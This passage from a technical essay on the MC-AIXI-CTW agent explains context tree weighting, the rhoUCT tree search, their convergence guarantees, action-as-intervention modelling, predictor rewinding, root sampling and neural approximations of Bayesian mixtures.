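This is 1/2 at the start, 1/4 after a single 0, and about 0.86 after nine 1s and a 0. Like Laplace's rule, the formula averages over coins of every bias, but its prior gives more weight to strongly biased ones, so it adapts faster to a bit that never changes. The KT estimator gives a run of a thousand 1s at a leaf a probability of about 1/56, compared with 1/1,001 under Laplace's rule. Willems and colleagues show that on any sequence of n bits, the log loss of the KT estimator exceeds that of the best fixed bias by at most ½ log<sub>2</sub> n + 1 bits. They add that no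 such bound holds for Laplace's rule.

### Averaging over every tree

The shape of the tree is the harder problem. Earlier compression methods estimated which context mattered at each point and needed extra constants to control that estimate. Willems and colleagues instead average over all trees up to a maximum depth D.

The weights in this average come from a code for trees. To encode a tree, we start at the root and write a 1 for each node that splits and a 0 for each leaf, except that we write nothing for leaves at depth D because they cannot split. If the code for tree M has Γ(M) bits, M has prior weight 2<sup>−Γ(M)</sup>. The three-leaf tree above has the code 10100 when D is 3, so its weight is 1/32. When D is 2, its code is 101 and its weight is 1/8. A tree with only a root has weight 1/2 for any D above 0. The weights of all the trees sum to 1, and as in Solomonoff's prior, trees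 with shorter descriptions get more weight.

The number of possible trees grows from 2 at a maximum depth of 1 to 5, 26 and 677 at depths of 2, 3 and 4. Each number is one more than the square of the previous number, because a tree is either a single leaf or a root with any pair of shallower trees below it. At a maximum depth of 8 there are about 2 × 10<sup>45</sup> trees, and Veness and colleagues used a depth of 96 for most of their test problems.

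CTW covers all of them with one data structure, the context tree, which is a full binary tree of depth D. Each node stands for a context, and its label lists the bits of that context with the most recent first. The node stores the number of 0s and 1s that have followed its context, and P<sub>kt</sub>, the probability that the KT estimator gave to that subsequence as a whole. From these values CTW computes a weighted probability for each node n:

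$$P_w^{\,n}=\begin{cases}P_{kt}^{\,n} & \text{if } n \text{ is at depth } D,\\[4pt] \tfrac12 P_{kt}^{\,n}+\tfrac12\,P_w^{\,n0}\,P_w^{\,n1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The term P<sub>kt</sub> covers the trees that stop at n, and the product covers those that split there. Each factor of 1/2 corresponds to one bit of the code.

The product makes the method efficient. The values P<sub>w</sub> at the children n0 and n1 are each a weighted sum over every possible subtree below that child. Multiplying two sums gives the sum of the products of all pairs of their terms. With D = 3, one multiplication of two five-term sums at the root covers 25 of the 26 trees, and the remaining tree is the root alone. By induction from the bottom up, the root's weighted probability equals the sum over all trees of each tree's prior weight times the probability it assigned to the data. This sum is exactly the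 mixture ξ for a model class of prediction suffix trees.

CTW can process each new bit quickly because only one context of each length precedes it. Only the values at the D + 1 nodes from the root to one leaf change, and CTW reuses the stored values of the nodes beside that path. With a depth of 96, it updates 97 nodes per bit. The number of trees grows doubly exponentially with D, so summing over them one by one would take time proportional to 2<sup>2<sup>D</sup></sup>, while CTW takes time proportional to D.

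To predict the next bit, CTW computes what the root's weighted probability would be if that bit were a 1 and divides this by the current value. The same calculation for a 0 gives the remaining probability, so the two predictions sum to 1 and, unlike with Solomonoff's prior, no probability mass is missing. Every prediction is an exact fraction, apart from rounding in the program, so full expectimax with this predictor would terminate.

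### A worked example

Veness and colleagues illustrate the method with a context tree of depth 2 and the history 1001. The first two bits, 1 and 0, serve only as context. The table shows what each node has recorded after the third and fourth bits, together with its weighted probability. Nodes 10 and 11 stay empty, and an empty node has a weighted probability of 1.

| Node | Record after third bit | P<sub>w</sub> | Record after fourth bit | P<sub>w</sub> |
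|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 0 | 1/2 | 01 | 5/32 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 01 | 3/16 |
| 1 | empty | 1 | empty | 1 |
| 00 | empty | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The third bit is a 0, and the two bits before it are a 1 and then a 0, so it goes into the records of the root, node 0 and node 01. The KT estimator gives the first bit in a record a probability of 1/2. All five trees therefore give this bit a probability of 1/2, and the root's weighted probability is also 1/2.

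The fourth bit, a 1, follows two 0s, so it goes to the root, node 0 and node 00. The root and node 0 have each recorded a 0 and then a 1, and the KT estimator gives that pair a probability of 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. Node 0 has a weighted probability of ½ · 1/8 + ½ · (1/2 · 1/2) = 3/16, and the root has one of ½ · 1/8 + ½ · (3/16 · 1) = 5/32. The root's weighted probability was 1/2 before this bit, so CTW gave the fourth bit a probability of 5/32 divided by 1/2, or 5/16.

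With only five trees, we can check this by listing them. The root alone has weight 1/2, and the other four trees have 1/8 each. Two of those four split node 0, so the fourth bit is the first in its context and they give a 1 a probability of 1/2. In the other three trees, which have a total weight of 3/4, a 0 has already occurred in the same context, so they give a 1 a probability of 1/4. The weighted average is 3/4 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 5/16. After the 1 arrives, the trees that split node 0 have a posterior weight of 2/5, up from 1/4. CTW never computes these weights explicitly, but its stored values include their effect.

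### One tree for each percept bit

A single context tree has a disadvantage for an agent because it treats the history as one stream of bits. Its predictions don't depend on whether the next bit is the first bit of an observation or the last bit of a reward, unless the recent bits happen to reveal this. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010), a shorter account of the agent, used a single tree of this kind.

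The fuller version, which Veness and colleagues call factored action-conditional CTW (FAC-CTW), uses one tree for each bit in a percept, so Tiger needs nine. Tree i predicts only the i-th bit of each percept. It can also use the percept bits already predicted in the current cycle, and its depth is D + i − 1 so that every tree covers the same stretch of earlier history.

MC-AIXI-CTW's model class contains every combination of one tree shape per percept bit. The weight of a combination is the product of the weights of its tree shapes, so the sum over all combinations factors into a product of separate sums, and CTW computes each as before. The result is still an exact Bayesian mixture. Treating a whole percept as one symbol from a large alphabet would prevent the predictor from exploiting structure within the percept. In noughts and crosses, for example, the nine squares can show 19,683 patterns,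 and each would be a separate symbol.

The agent learns to predict rewards in the same way as observations. Before Tiger begins, the predictor assigns equal probability to all 128 values of the seven reward bits, although the game uses only three of those values. CTW never gives the others zero probability, but it learns to give them very little.

### Sampling the future

ρUCT builds part of the expectimax tree by simulating one possible future at a time. Each node is a history. A history that ends with a percept is a decision node, where the agent has to choose an action. A history that ends with an action is a chance node, where the environment model supplies a percept. The two kinds of node correspond to the maximum and the sum in the expectimax formula. For each node, the search stores a visit count T and the average reward total, V̂, of the simulations that have passed through it.

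Each simulation starts at the root, the agent's actual history. At a decision node, the search first tries any action that it has not yet tried there. Once it has tried them all, it takes the action with the highest score:

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

Here m is the remaining horizon, and α and β are the lowest and highest possible rewards. Dividing by m(β − α) puts values from problems with different reward ranges and horizons on a common scale. The square root term is an exploration bonus that shrinks each time the search takes the action and grows slowly when the search takes others. This rule, UCB, comes from the study of multi-armed bandits, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines while playing them. A low value of the constant C produces a deep, narrow tree, and a high value produces a shallow, wide one.

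At a chance node, the search samples one percept from the model, bit by bit. If the resulting history is not in the tree yet, the search adds it as a new decision node and completes the simulation with a rollout, picking actions uniformly at random and sampling percepts from the model until it reaches the horizon. It then adds up the rewards and updates the averages and visit counts along the path. A percept enters the tree only after the model has produced it in some simulation, so the tree stays small, whereas full expectimax would need a branch for every possible percept.

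The example with actions L, R and S shows why the tree matters. With a horizon of 2, L is worth 1.5 under the mixture of environments A and B, and S is worth 1.2. If the second action is random, it makes no use of what L revealed. Starting with L then yields only 1.03 on average and starting with S yields 1.13, so early simulations favor S.

Suppose the root has had 21 visits. The first was a plain rollout, and the others took S eight times and L and R six times each, with the averages just given. With C = 1, S scores 1.13/2 + √(ln 21 / 8) = 1.18, while L and R score 1.03/2 + √(ln 21 / 6) = 1.23. L and R score higher because of their larger exploration bonus, so the search picks one of them at random. Each return to L adds visits to the decision nodes below it. At the node where L has given a reward of 1, the search soon finds that a second L always gives a reward of 1 and chooses it increasingly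 often. The average for a first L then rises towards 1.5.

V̂ averages over every action the search has tried, including poor ones, while expectimax takes a maximum. The average approaches the maximum only because an ever larger share of the visits goes to the best action. The search can stop at any time and return the action with the highest average. With unlimited simulations, the tree would grow into the full expectimax tree and the search would no longer use rollouts, but in a limited search the result depends heavily on their quality.

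During a simulation, the agent updates its context trees with each sampled percept as if it had arrived, then restores them to their earlier state. In Tiger, with a horizon of 5, simulating one future requires updates to about 4,500 nodes. The work grows in proportion to the depth D, the horizon and the number of bits in a percept. It doesn't grow with the agent's age, so Veness and colleagues consider it reasonable to run the agent for millions of cycles.

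### The agent's loop

In each cycle, the agent runs ρUCT from its current history until it reaches its time or simulation limit. It then usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but occasionally takes a random one because its planning horizon is too short to capture the full benefit of exploring. The environment returns a percept, the agent updates its context trees with the percept's bits, and the next cycle begins. The agent may keep the part of the search tree below the action it took and the percept it received, and start the next search from there.

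### What the predictor can learn

The bound on ξ's total error in AIXI assumes that the true environment μ is in the model class. The restricted class of CTW may not contain it. Theorem 1 of Veness and colleagues, which they adapt from Hutter, covers this case too. For any sequence of actions and any n, the total expected squared error of the mixture's predictions over n cycles is at most

$$\min_{\rho}\;\bigl\{-\ln w_\rho+D_{1:n}(\mu\,\|\,\rho)\bigr\}$$

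where the minimum runs over the candidates ρ in the class, w<sub>ρ</sub> is the prior weight of ρ, and D<sub>1:n</sub>(μ ‖ ρ) is the expected excess log loss of ρ over μ in the first n cycles. As with AIXI, the squared error is at most the mixture's expected excess log loss over μ. The mixture always gives the percepts at least w<sub>ρ</sub> times the probability that ρ gives them, so its total log loss exceeds that of ρ by at most −ln w<sub>ρ</sub>.

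The theorem assumes nothing about μ, but it is useful only if some candidate approximates μ well. If the excess log loss of the best candidate grows more slowly than n, the average error per cycle tends to zero. If the mixture keeps predicting badly, the class contains no good model of the environment.

Veness and colleagues show that CTW has a good candidate model among those it mixes when the environment is stationary and n-Markov. In an n-Markov environment, the next percept depends only on the next action and the last n cycles. The environment is stationary if this dependence is the same at all times. Fully observed Markov decision processes with fixed rules meet both conditions. Any stationary n-Markov environment can be represented exactly by a set of sufficiently deep suffix trees, one for each percept bit, with fixed probabilities at the leaves.

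CTW's model class doesn't contain trees with fixed probabilities, because the KT estimates keep changing as data arrive. But learning a leaf's probability adds little to the KT estimator's log loss, so the excess log loss of a tree with the right shape grows only logarithmically with the amount of data. Willems and colleagues prove a similar bound for every individual sequence, not only on average. For the three-leaf tree with D = 3, CTW's log loss over 1,000 bits exceeds that of a predictor that knows both the tree and its probabilities by at most 20.6 bits. Of these, 5 bits come from not knowing the tree's shape, and the rest come from learning its three probabilities.

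If the context depth is large enough, the total squared error over n cycles is therefore O(log n), and the average error per cycle falls as (log n)/n. The constant can be large, though. For an environment that needs nine trees with 100 leaves each, the bound on average squared error per cycle is about 0.4 over the first 10,000 cycles, out of a possible 2. Over the first million cycles, it is 0.006.

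Both the depth limit and the number of leaves restrict what the agent can learn. The depth limit counts bits, so a longer encoding of each cycle shortens the agent's memory. A depth of 96 covers almost nine cycles of Tiger, at 11 bits per cycle, but fewer than four cycles of the largest test problem, a version of Pacman with 26 bits per cycle. If a door opens only when the agent picked up a key 50 cycles ago, and nothing it has perceived since indicates whether it did, no tree in the class can predict whether the door will open. Willems and colleagues mention a version of CTW without a depth limit, but in the worst case its time per bit grows with the length of the history.

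When the next bit depends on many earlier bits at once, the tree can need exponentially many leaves, even within the depth limit, and each leaf learns only from its own share of the data. Veness and colleagues say that the agent would then need a prohibitive amount of experience, and that it would be unrealistic to expect it to cope with real images or sound. One remedy they suggest is to build contexts from the answers to yes-or-no questions about the history instead of from its most recent bits, which would not change the CTW recursion.

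### Whether the search converges

The corresponding result for ρUCT is consistency. As the number of simulations from a history h goes to infinity, the probability that V̂(h) lies within any given distance of the exact expectimax value tends to 1, and the probability of choosing a suboptimal action tends to 0. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* states this for any environment model ρ, with the exact value calculated under that same ρ. To justify it, Veness and colleagues treat each history as a state, which turns the problem into a Markov decision process with a finite horizon, and then rely on the theorem that Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published with UCT in 2006.

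That theorem's proof has a gap. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, point out that the logarithmic bonus suits a bandit whose payoffs are independent and follow a fixed distribution. In a search tree, the payoff of an action near the root depends on choices further down, and those choices change as the search proceeds. The original proof uses a lemma that requires a form of independence these payoffs lack. It also claims that large deviations become exponentially rare, which is unlikely to hold even for ordinary bandits.

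The limit itself still seems to hold, since a simpler argument supports it. The bonus of a neglected action grows without bound, so the search tries every action infinitely often. At the bottom of the tree, averages converge by the law of large numbers. Suppose the averages for all the actions at some higher node converge too. The search then selects an inferior action only when its bonus is large, so visits to that action eventually grow only as fast as the logarithm of the node's total visits. The action's share of the visits tends to zero, and the node's average converges to the value of the best action. The same reasoning applies to each level above.

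This argument gives no rate of convergence. Shah and colleagues obtain one by replacing the bonus √(log t / s) with a multiple of t<sup>1/4</sup>/s<sup>1/2</sup>, where t is the number of visits to the node and s is the number of times the search has tried the action there. Ignoring constant factors, the bonus for t = 10,000 and s = 100 rises from 0.3 to 1, so the search explores more. The error at the root then shrinks as 1/√n after n simulations, apart from a remainder from errors in the leaf value estimates.

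*Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes that result as limited to deterministic dynamics, but ρUCT samples its percepts randomly. Cömer, Blüml and colleagues extend the underlying bandit bounds to random transitions in *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (2025). *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2024) proves the 1/√n rate for a stochastic tree search with a similar bonus. None of these rates covers the version of ρUCT that Veness and colleagues published, which uses the logarithmic bonus. *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) still describes the convergence guarantees for that bonus as unclear.

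UCT can converge extremely slowly. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* shows that on some trees of depth D, the reward UCT loses before it settles on the best path can be as large as D − 1 nested exponentials of D. For a depth of 4 that is e<sup>e<sup>e<sup>4</sup></sup></sup>, which has about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> digits. In such trees, the choices that lead to the best path look poor for a very long time. Veness and colleagues acknowledge that the bandit guarantee does not carry over to trees and justify UCB by its success in practice.

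### A guarantee for the whole agent

Separate results for the predictor and the search do not show that the agent earns much reward. Veness and colleagues bound the error in the values that a planner calculates with CTW's predictions. They also give a result about reward, Theorem 3, which concerns *self-optimising* policies. The average reward of such a policy approaches the best achievable average in every environment of the class as the agent's lifetime grows.

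The theorem shows that the agent is self-optimising if it plans by exact expectimax under ξ to the end of its life, and if the class of environments is countable and every environment in it is stationary, n-Markov and *ergodic*. In an ergodic environment, some policy makes every possible stretch of n cycles recur infinitely often, so the agent can recover from any mistake. This condition excludes Hutter's example of heaven and hell, where the first action determines which of the two the agent stays in forever.

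The proof first turns each environment into a finite Markov decision process whose states are the possible contents of the last n cycles. Hutter had shown that any countable class of such processes has a self-optimising policy if the processes are ergodic. By definition, the agent's own policy has the smallest possible shortfall from the best achievable reward, averaged over the class with the prior weights. Its average shortfall is therefore no larger than that of the self-optimising policy, which tends to zero per cycle. Since every environment has a positive weight and no shortfall is negative, the agent's shortfall per cycle must also tend to zero in each environment, so its policy is self-optimising too.

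MC-AIXI-CTW does not meet these conditions. Its KT estimators average over a continuum of possible probabilities at each leaf, so its model class is uncountable and no single environment in it has positive weight. Veness and colleagues say their argument for the agent "isn't completely rigorous" for this reason. They suggest replacing each KT estimator with a mixture over a fine grid of probabilities, which would behave almost identically. The grid would have to leave out 0 and 1, because a tree that repeats the last reward with certainty would bring heaven and hell back into the class. When they wrote, it was an open question whether a similar theorem holds for continuous mixtures.

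The planner also departs further from the theorem's assumptions than the predictor does. The theorem assumes an exact search to the end of the agent's life, while the agent samples 500 futures per decision in its learning phase, with a horizon of 2 to 12 cycles, and sometimes acts at random.

### Separable in definition

If we put CTW's mixture into the expectimax formula, the denominators of the successive predictions cancel, and the action that ρUCT approximates is

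$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{x_t}\cdots\max_{a_{t+m-1}}\sum_{x_{t+m-1}}\bigl[r_t+\cdots+r_{t+m-1}\bigr]\sum_{M}2^{-\Gamma(M)}\Pr(x_{1:t+m-1}\mid M,\,a_{1:t+m-1})$$

Here M stands for a combination of trees, one per percept bit, and Γ(M) is the total length of their codes. The planning part is identical to AIXI's, but the prediction part uses trees instead of programs and the length of a tree's code instead of the length of a program.

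Induction and planning are therefore separable in the definition of MC-AIXI-CTW, as they are in AIXI's. The CTW recursion does not refer to values, horizons or how the agent chooses actions, and it treats reward bits like any other bits. ρUCT works with any environment model from which it can sample percepts, and it never accesses a context tree directly. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* describes value estimation as "decoupled" from context estimation, and concludes that ρUCT should make good local decisions if CTW predicts well.

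## What a tree search needs from its predictor

The access premise, that a planner needs only percept probabilities, holds for the expectimax formula. A program that must run the search in limited time needs more from its predictor, and a sequence predictor can forecast data well without providing it.

### Actions as interventions

In the earlier example, L gives a reward of 1 in environment A, R gives a reward of 1 in environment B, and the safe action S gives 0.6 in both. Suppose we have records from a controller that could observe which environment it was in. In A it took L 80% of the time and R and S 10% each. In B it took R 80% of the time and L and S 10% each. A and B were equally common.

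In these records, eight out of every nine uses of L happened in A, so L yielded a reward of 1 about 89% of the time. A predictor trained on the records would learn this frequency, and no other prediction would have a lower expected log loss on them. A planner with a horizon of 1 would value L at 0.89 and prefer it to S. But the agent cannot observe which environment it is in, so it takes L in both A and B and receives an average reward of 0.5, less than the 0.6 that S would have yielded.

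The mistake is to treat the action as evidence. A planner has to treat it as an *intervention*, a choice that comes from outside the environment and reveals nothing about the hidden facts that might have led someone else to make it. The two treatments give different posterior weights after an action a:

$$\text{evidence:}\quad w_\nu(ha)=w_\nu(h)\,\frac{\nu(a\mid h)}{\xi(a\mid h)}\qquad\qquad\text{intervention:}\quad w_\nu(ha)=w_\nu(h)$$

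The fraction requires candidates that predict actions as well as percepts. In the records, L has probability 0.8 under A and 0.45 overall, so taking L raises A's weight from 0.5 to 0.89. AIXI's candidates do not predict actions, so its own choices do not change their weights.

For the same reason, the agent's version of CTW must not predict action bits. If the fourth bit of the history 1001 in the worked example had been an action and CTW had predicted it, the agent would have changed its weights for the five trees merely by acting.

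Even with plenty of data, a universal predictor may not predict well for every sequence of actions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examine an agent they call joint AIXI, which applies Solomonoff's distribution to the whole history, including actions, and obtains percept probabilities by conditioning on the past and the latest action. In one of their environments, the reward copies the agent's last action, 0 or 1. For some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's predictor assigns to all the correct rewards so far tends to zero. Hutter's mixture ξ keeps that probability above a positive constant for any sequence of actions.

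This failure is a worst case that requires an adversary to choose an uncomputable sequence of actions. Wyeth and Hutter consider adversarial actions because AIXI's own choices are harder to compute than anything its predictor covers, but they do not know whether joint AIXI would ever produce such a sequence. The failure also requires the predictor's next-symbol probabilities to sum to less than 1. If they are rescaled to sum to 1, the predictor learns every deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, even against an adversary. It is an open question whether the rescaled predictor also learns stochastic environments, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

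The order of the steps matters too. Joint AIXI averages the candidates and then conditions on the action. The alternative is to extract each candidate's percept probabilities first, then average them with weights that depend only on how well each candidate predicted percepts. In the example with the records, this gives L its correct value of 0.5. Wyeth and Hutter show that the resulting mixture gives every sequence of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Hutter's ξ gives it.

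The access premise must therefore be amended to say that the planner needs the probabilities of what would follow if the agent took an action, not of what has followed when the action occurred. Any planner that compares actions needs these probabilities, whatever its horizon or search method, so this requirement alone does not make the choice of predictor depend on the choice of planner.

### Rewinding the predictor

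The search updates the predictor along each imagined history, so by the end of a simulation the predictor has learned from m cycles that never took place. The next simulation has to start from the real history again.

For CTW, Veness and colleagues consider several ways of restoring the model to its state before a simulation. Copying the context trees before each simulation takes too long, because the trees grow with experience. Rebuilding them from the real history takes O(tD log(|O||R|)) time, where t is the agent's age in cycles, D is the context depth, and the logarithm is the number of bits in a percept. Veness and colleagues prefer to undo the simulated updates in reverse order, which takes O(Dm log(|O||R|)) time.

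Undoing an update is easy because CTW stores little more than counts. In the example with the history 1001, the fourth bit was a 1, and the KT estimator at the root gave it a probability of 1/4. To remove it, we subtract one from the root's count of 1s and divide the stored KT probability of 1/8 by 1/4, which gives the earlier value of 1/2. The same steps restore nodes 0 and 00. We then recompute the weighted probabilities from the bottom up, which changes the root's weighted probability from 5/32 back to 1/2.

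Undoing a five-cycle simulation of Tiger takes about 4,500 node updates, as many as the simulation itself. Rebuilding the trees would take about 23 million for an agent that has run for 25,000 cycles. The ratio between the two is t/m, where t is the number of cycles the agent has run and m is the number simulated. Here it is 5,000, and it grows as the agent runs longer.

Some other predictors cannot undo their updates. For example, some data compressors halve their counts and round down when the counts reach a limit, so that old data matter less. A count of 3 could then have been 6 or 7 before the halving. Such a predictor could still use copy-on-write, another method that Veness and colleagues suggest, which copies only the nodes a simulation changes and discards the copies afterwards. The search therefore needs some way to restore the predictor in time that doesn't grow with the agent's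 age, but the updates don't strictly have to be reversible. A predictor used only for forecasting doesn't need this, because it never has to undo an observation.

### The shared time budget

Suppose the agent has T seconds for each decision, and it takes c seconds to sample one percept and undo its effects. A simulation samples m percepts, so the number of simulations is

$$N=\frac{T}{m\,c}$$

For CTW, c is roughly proportional to the context depth D. Veness and colleagues report that 25,000 simulations in Tiger took 10.6 seconds at a horizon of 5, so c is about 85 microseconds and one second allows about 2,400 simulations. Those runs used a depth of 96, at which each percept affects 909 nodes. At a depth of 32, each percept would affect 333 nodes, and one second would allow about 6,400 simulations if nearly all the time goes into the context trees.

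Choosing D by log loss alone hardly takes this extra computation into account. With the greater maximum depth, the code for a tree needs at most one more bit for each leaf at depth 32, so the log-loss guarantee gets only slightly worse, and the predictor covers every environment that needs a longer context. Forecasting alone would take three times the computation on each real bit, but an agent that plans also does the extra computation on every imagined bit, and there are thousands of those for each real one.

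Losing these simulations would increase the sampling error of an average by a factor of about 1.65, because that error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. In a problem with 8 action–percept pairs per cycle, a search that covered every path would lose only about half a cycle of depth, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the horizon. This modest loss is worth accepting only if the longer context reveals something important.

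The depth D and the horizon m draw on the same limited computing time, so Veness and colleagues chose a compromise between them for each problem. They used a depth of 32 and a horizon of 10 for a one-dimensional maze, 42 and 2 for a simplified form of poker, and 96 and 12 for a 4 × 4 grid. The definition of MC-AIXI-CTW keeps the predictor and planner separate, but its designers took each into account when setting the main parameter of the other.

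### Drawing one environment per simulation

A designer can change the planner so that it needs fewer predictor updates, rather than reducing the computation each update takes. Silver and Veness (2010), in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, did this for agents that know the rules of their environment but cannot see its full state. ρUCT treats each history as a state, but Silver and Veness simulate from the hidden state. They point out that a simulator that samples the next percept from a history usually takes more computation and is harder to write.

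Their algorithm, POMCP, still builds a search tree of histories, but it starts each simulation by drawing one hidden state from the agent's current beliefs. The simulator then runs forward from that state, and the search never updates the beliefs during a simulation. Silver and Veness report that this technique, called *root sampling*, allows hundreds of thousands of simulations per second.

*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) extended the idea to agents that see the state but do not know the rules. Its algorithm, BAMCP, draws a complete set of rules from the posterior at the start of each simulation and uses it throughout.

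Such a search still captures the value of learning, even though the environment in each simulation is fixed, because the search tree groups simulations by history. Take a noisy version of the earlier example, in which L pays 1 with probability 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B. Of 100 simulations that start with L, about 50 use A and 50 use B. About 45 of the A simulations and 5 of the B simulations receive a reward of 1 and reach the node for that history. A therefore accounts for about 90% of the simulations at that node, which matches the posterior weight that Bayes' rule gives A after a reward of 1. Guez and colleagues prove that this agreement holds at every node.

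The proof requires the search to choose its actions independently of which environment it has drawn. Suppose the search always took L in A and R in B. Every simulation that tried L would then use A, and L would appear to be worth 0.9 instead of 0.5. This is the same error as in the controller's records, but here it arises inside the planner. UCT avoids it by choosing actions based on averages over all simulations that have passed through a node. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) relies on the same condition to justify root sampling.

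*Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) states that K simulations with a horizon of T need on the order of K draws from the posterior and one belief update, while the ordinary method needs TK draws and many updates. For 500 simulations with a horizon of 5, this reduces the number of draws from 2,500 to about 500.

The time this saves depends on the predictor. Guez and colleagues tested BAMCP on an infinite grid where each row and column has a hidden number, and the probability of a reward in a cell is the product of its row's and column's numbers. The posterior has no simple formula, so the agent has to approximate it by a long random sampling procedure. Repeating that procedure at every node of a search tree would be far too slow, but BAMCP runs it only at the root. It also draws the hidden numbers only for the rows and columns that a simulation visits, since a complete draw would never finish.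 Drawing only the values a simulation uses also made BAMCP 35 times faster in a maze with 264 states.

For their smaller problems, Guez and colleagues used simple priors whose updates take little compute, so root sampling saves less. It would also save less with CTW, which updates 97 nodes per bit. Root sampling would still be possible there, because the values stored in the context tree determine the posterior probability that a suffix tree stops at any node. A simulation could draw one suffix tree as it went along, with a fixed probability at each leaf, and would then have no counts to restore.

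BAMCP is designed to compute the same Bayes-optimal values as a search that updates its beliefs at every node, though its convergence proof relies on the UCT theorem, whose own proof has a gap. Its root sampling draws single environments from the mixture, so it depends on ξ being an average, a fact that expectimax never uses. BAMCP therefore could not run on a predictor that supplied only percept probabilities, as the access premise allows.

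POMCP goes further by using the search for part of the predictor's task, updating the agent's beliefs. Each node stores the hidden states of the simulations that passed through it. When the agent acts and receives a real percept, the states at the matching node become its new beliefs. If the search has rarely visited that node, it holds few states, so Silver and Veness add artificial noise to create more variety. The accuracy of the agent's beliefs therefore depends on which parts of the tree the planner explored.

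### Neural imitations of Bayesian mixtures

Another kind of predictor is a neural network trained to imitate a Bayesian mixture. According to *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), Grau-Moya and colleagues proposed in 2024 training networks on sequences that a universal Turing machine generates from programs of limited length and running time. Since each training sequence may come from a different program, the mixture over all the programs achieves the lowest average log loss. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network adapts to a new sequence only through the part of the sequence it receives as context. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* describes this as encoding an adaptive inference procedure in the network's forward computation, and notes that real networks only approximate the mixture because their capacity is limited and their training is imperfect.

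Whether such a network treats actions as interventions depends on its training data. Suwandi considers episodes in which the environment is drawn from the prior, one common policy chooses actions from the visible history, and the loss counts only percepts. The ideal mixture ξ then has the lowest possible loss. This argument no longer applies if the actions come from a demonstrator with information that the record omits, like the controller that could see A and B. He warns that training on whole transcripts does not by itself produce a causal model. Even with suitable data, the loss does not measure predictions for histories and actions that never occur in training, and a tree search may need those predictions.

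Rewinding a neural network is simpler than rewinding CTW. The network's weights do not change during a simulation, so removing the imagined cycles from the context restores its earlier state. A recurrent network would have to save its internal state before each simulation, but the size of that state doesn't grow with the agent's age. A network that also kept training during the agent's life would need its weights frozen while the agent plans.

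The drawback is that the context has to hold everything the network has learned about its present environment. In CTW, old bits still contribute to the counts after the record of which bits they were is lost. A network with a full context window loses old evidence altogether, and each imagined cycle pushes out a real one. Suwandi shows that a finite context puts a lower limit on the network's error that training cannot remove.

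Speed is the hardest requirement to meet. By a common rule of thumb, a network performs about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token. With 10 million weights, and one token for each of the nine percept bits in Tiger, each percept requires 180 million operations. Hardware that sustains a trillion operations per second would take 180 microseconds, about twice as long as CTW took on a workstation in 2010. With 10 billion weights, a percept would take 0.18 seconds, and a one-second search with a horizon of 5 would complete a single simulation. Encoding a whole percept as one token would make prediction nine times faster. Running many simulations at once would use the hardware more efficiently, but UCT chooses actions from the results of earlier simulations, so the search would have to change.

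Adding weights to a network, like adding depth to a context tree, may therefore lower the log loss, but it leaves time for fewer simulations. Root sampling doesn't obviously avoid this tradeoff, because the network approximates the average over environments without containing a list of environments to sample from. Repeatedly sampling the next percept from the network produces futures with the right probabilities, but each percept requires another network pass.

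### Engineering limits and limits of principle

One can reply that these are all engineering problems. A percept probability is a function of the history, so any predictor can compute it for an imagined history by starting again from the first cycle. Reversible updates and root sampling only save time, and a fast enough computer would make them unnecessary. This is a good defence of separability in definition, because expectimax needs only the percept probabilities, provided they treat actions as interventions.

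It is a weaker defence of separability in design, which concerns agents with limited time. A computer ten times faster allows ten times as many simulations at every context depth, but tripling the depth still removes about two-thirds of them. The trade-off disappears only when more time would no longer improve one of the parts. If the next percept in Tiger depended on only the last three cycles, a context of about 40 bits would hold everything relevant, and the designer could give all the remaining time to the search. Faster computers bring more problems to that point, so a designer may be able to choose the two parts separately on small problems.

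With some predictors, even a much faster computer can search only slightly further ahead. For the speed prior S<sub>Fast</sub>, each further bit the search imagines multiplies the bound on computing time by about four. If actual running times grow at that rate, a computer a thousand times faster can search five bits further ahead, which is less than half a cycle of Tiger.

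## Whether better predictions give better decisions

For MC-AIXI-CTW, a theorem about the values its planner calculates gives some support to the accuracy premise, that a predictor with lower log loss gives better decisions.

### Value errors under a fixed policy

Theorem 2 of Veness and colleagues compares two values of a policy π after each history h<sub>t</sub>. One is the expected reward over the next few cycles under the CTW mixture ξ, and the other is the expected reward in the true environment μ. If the agent follows π for a lifetime of b cycles, looks at most H cycles ahead, and receives rewards between 0 and r<sub>max</sub>, then

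$$\sum_{t=1}^{b}\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(v_\xi(\pi,h_t)-v_\mu(\pi,h_t)\bigr)^2\Bigr]\;\le\;2H^3r_{\max}^2\,B(b)$$

Here B(b) is the earlier bound on the mixture's excess log loss over b cycles. It grows only as log b, so the average squared error in the values shrinks as (log b)/b.

The factor H³ comes from squaring the difference between the two values and from the overlap between forecasts. The values differ by at most Hr<sub>max</sub> times the summed differences between the probabilities that ξ and μ assign to each possible future. Squaring this bound gives H², and Pinsker's inequality bounds the squared sum of differences by twice the forecast's excess log loss. Forecasts made in successive cycles overlap, so the proof counts each cycle's log loss up to H times, which adds the third H.

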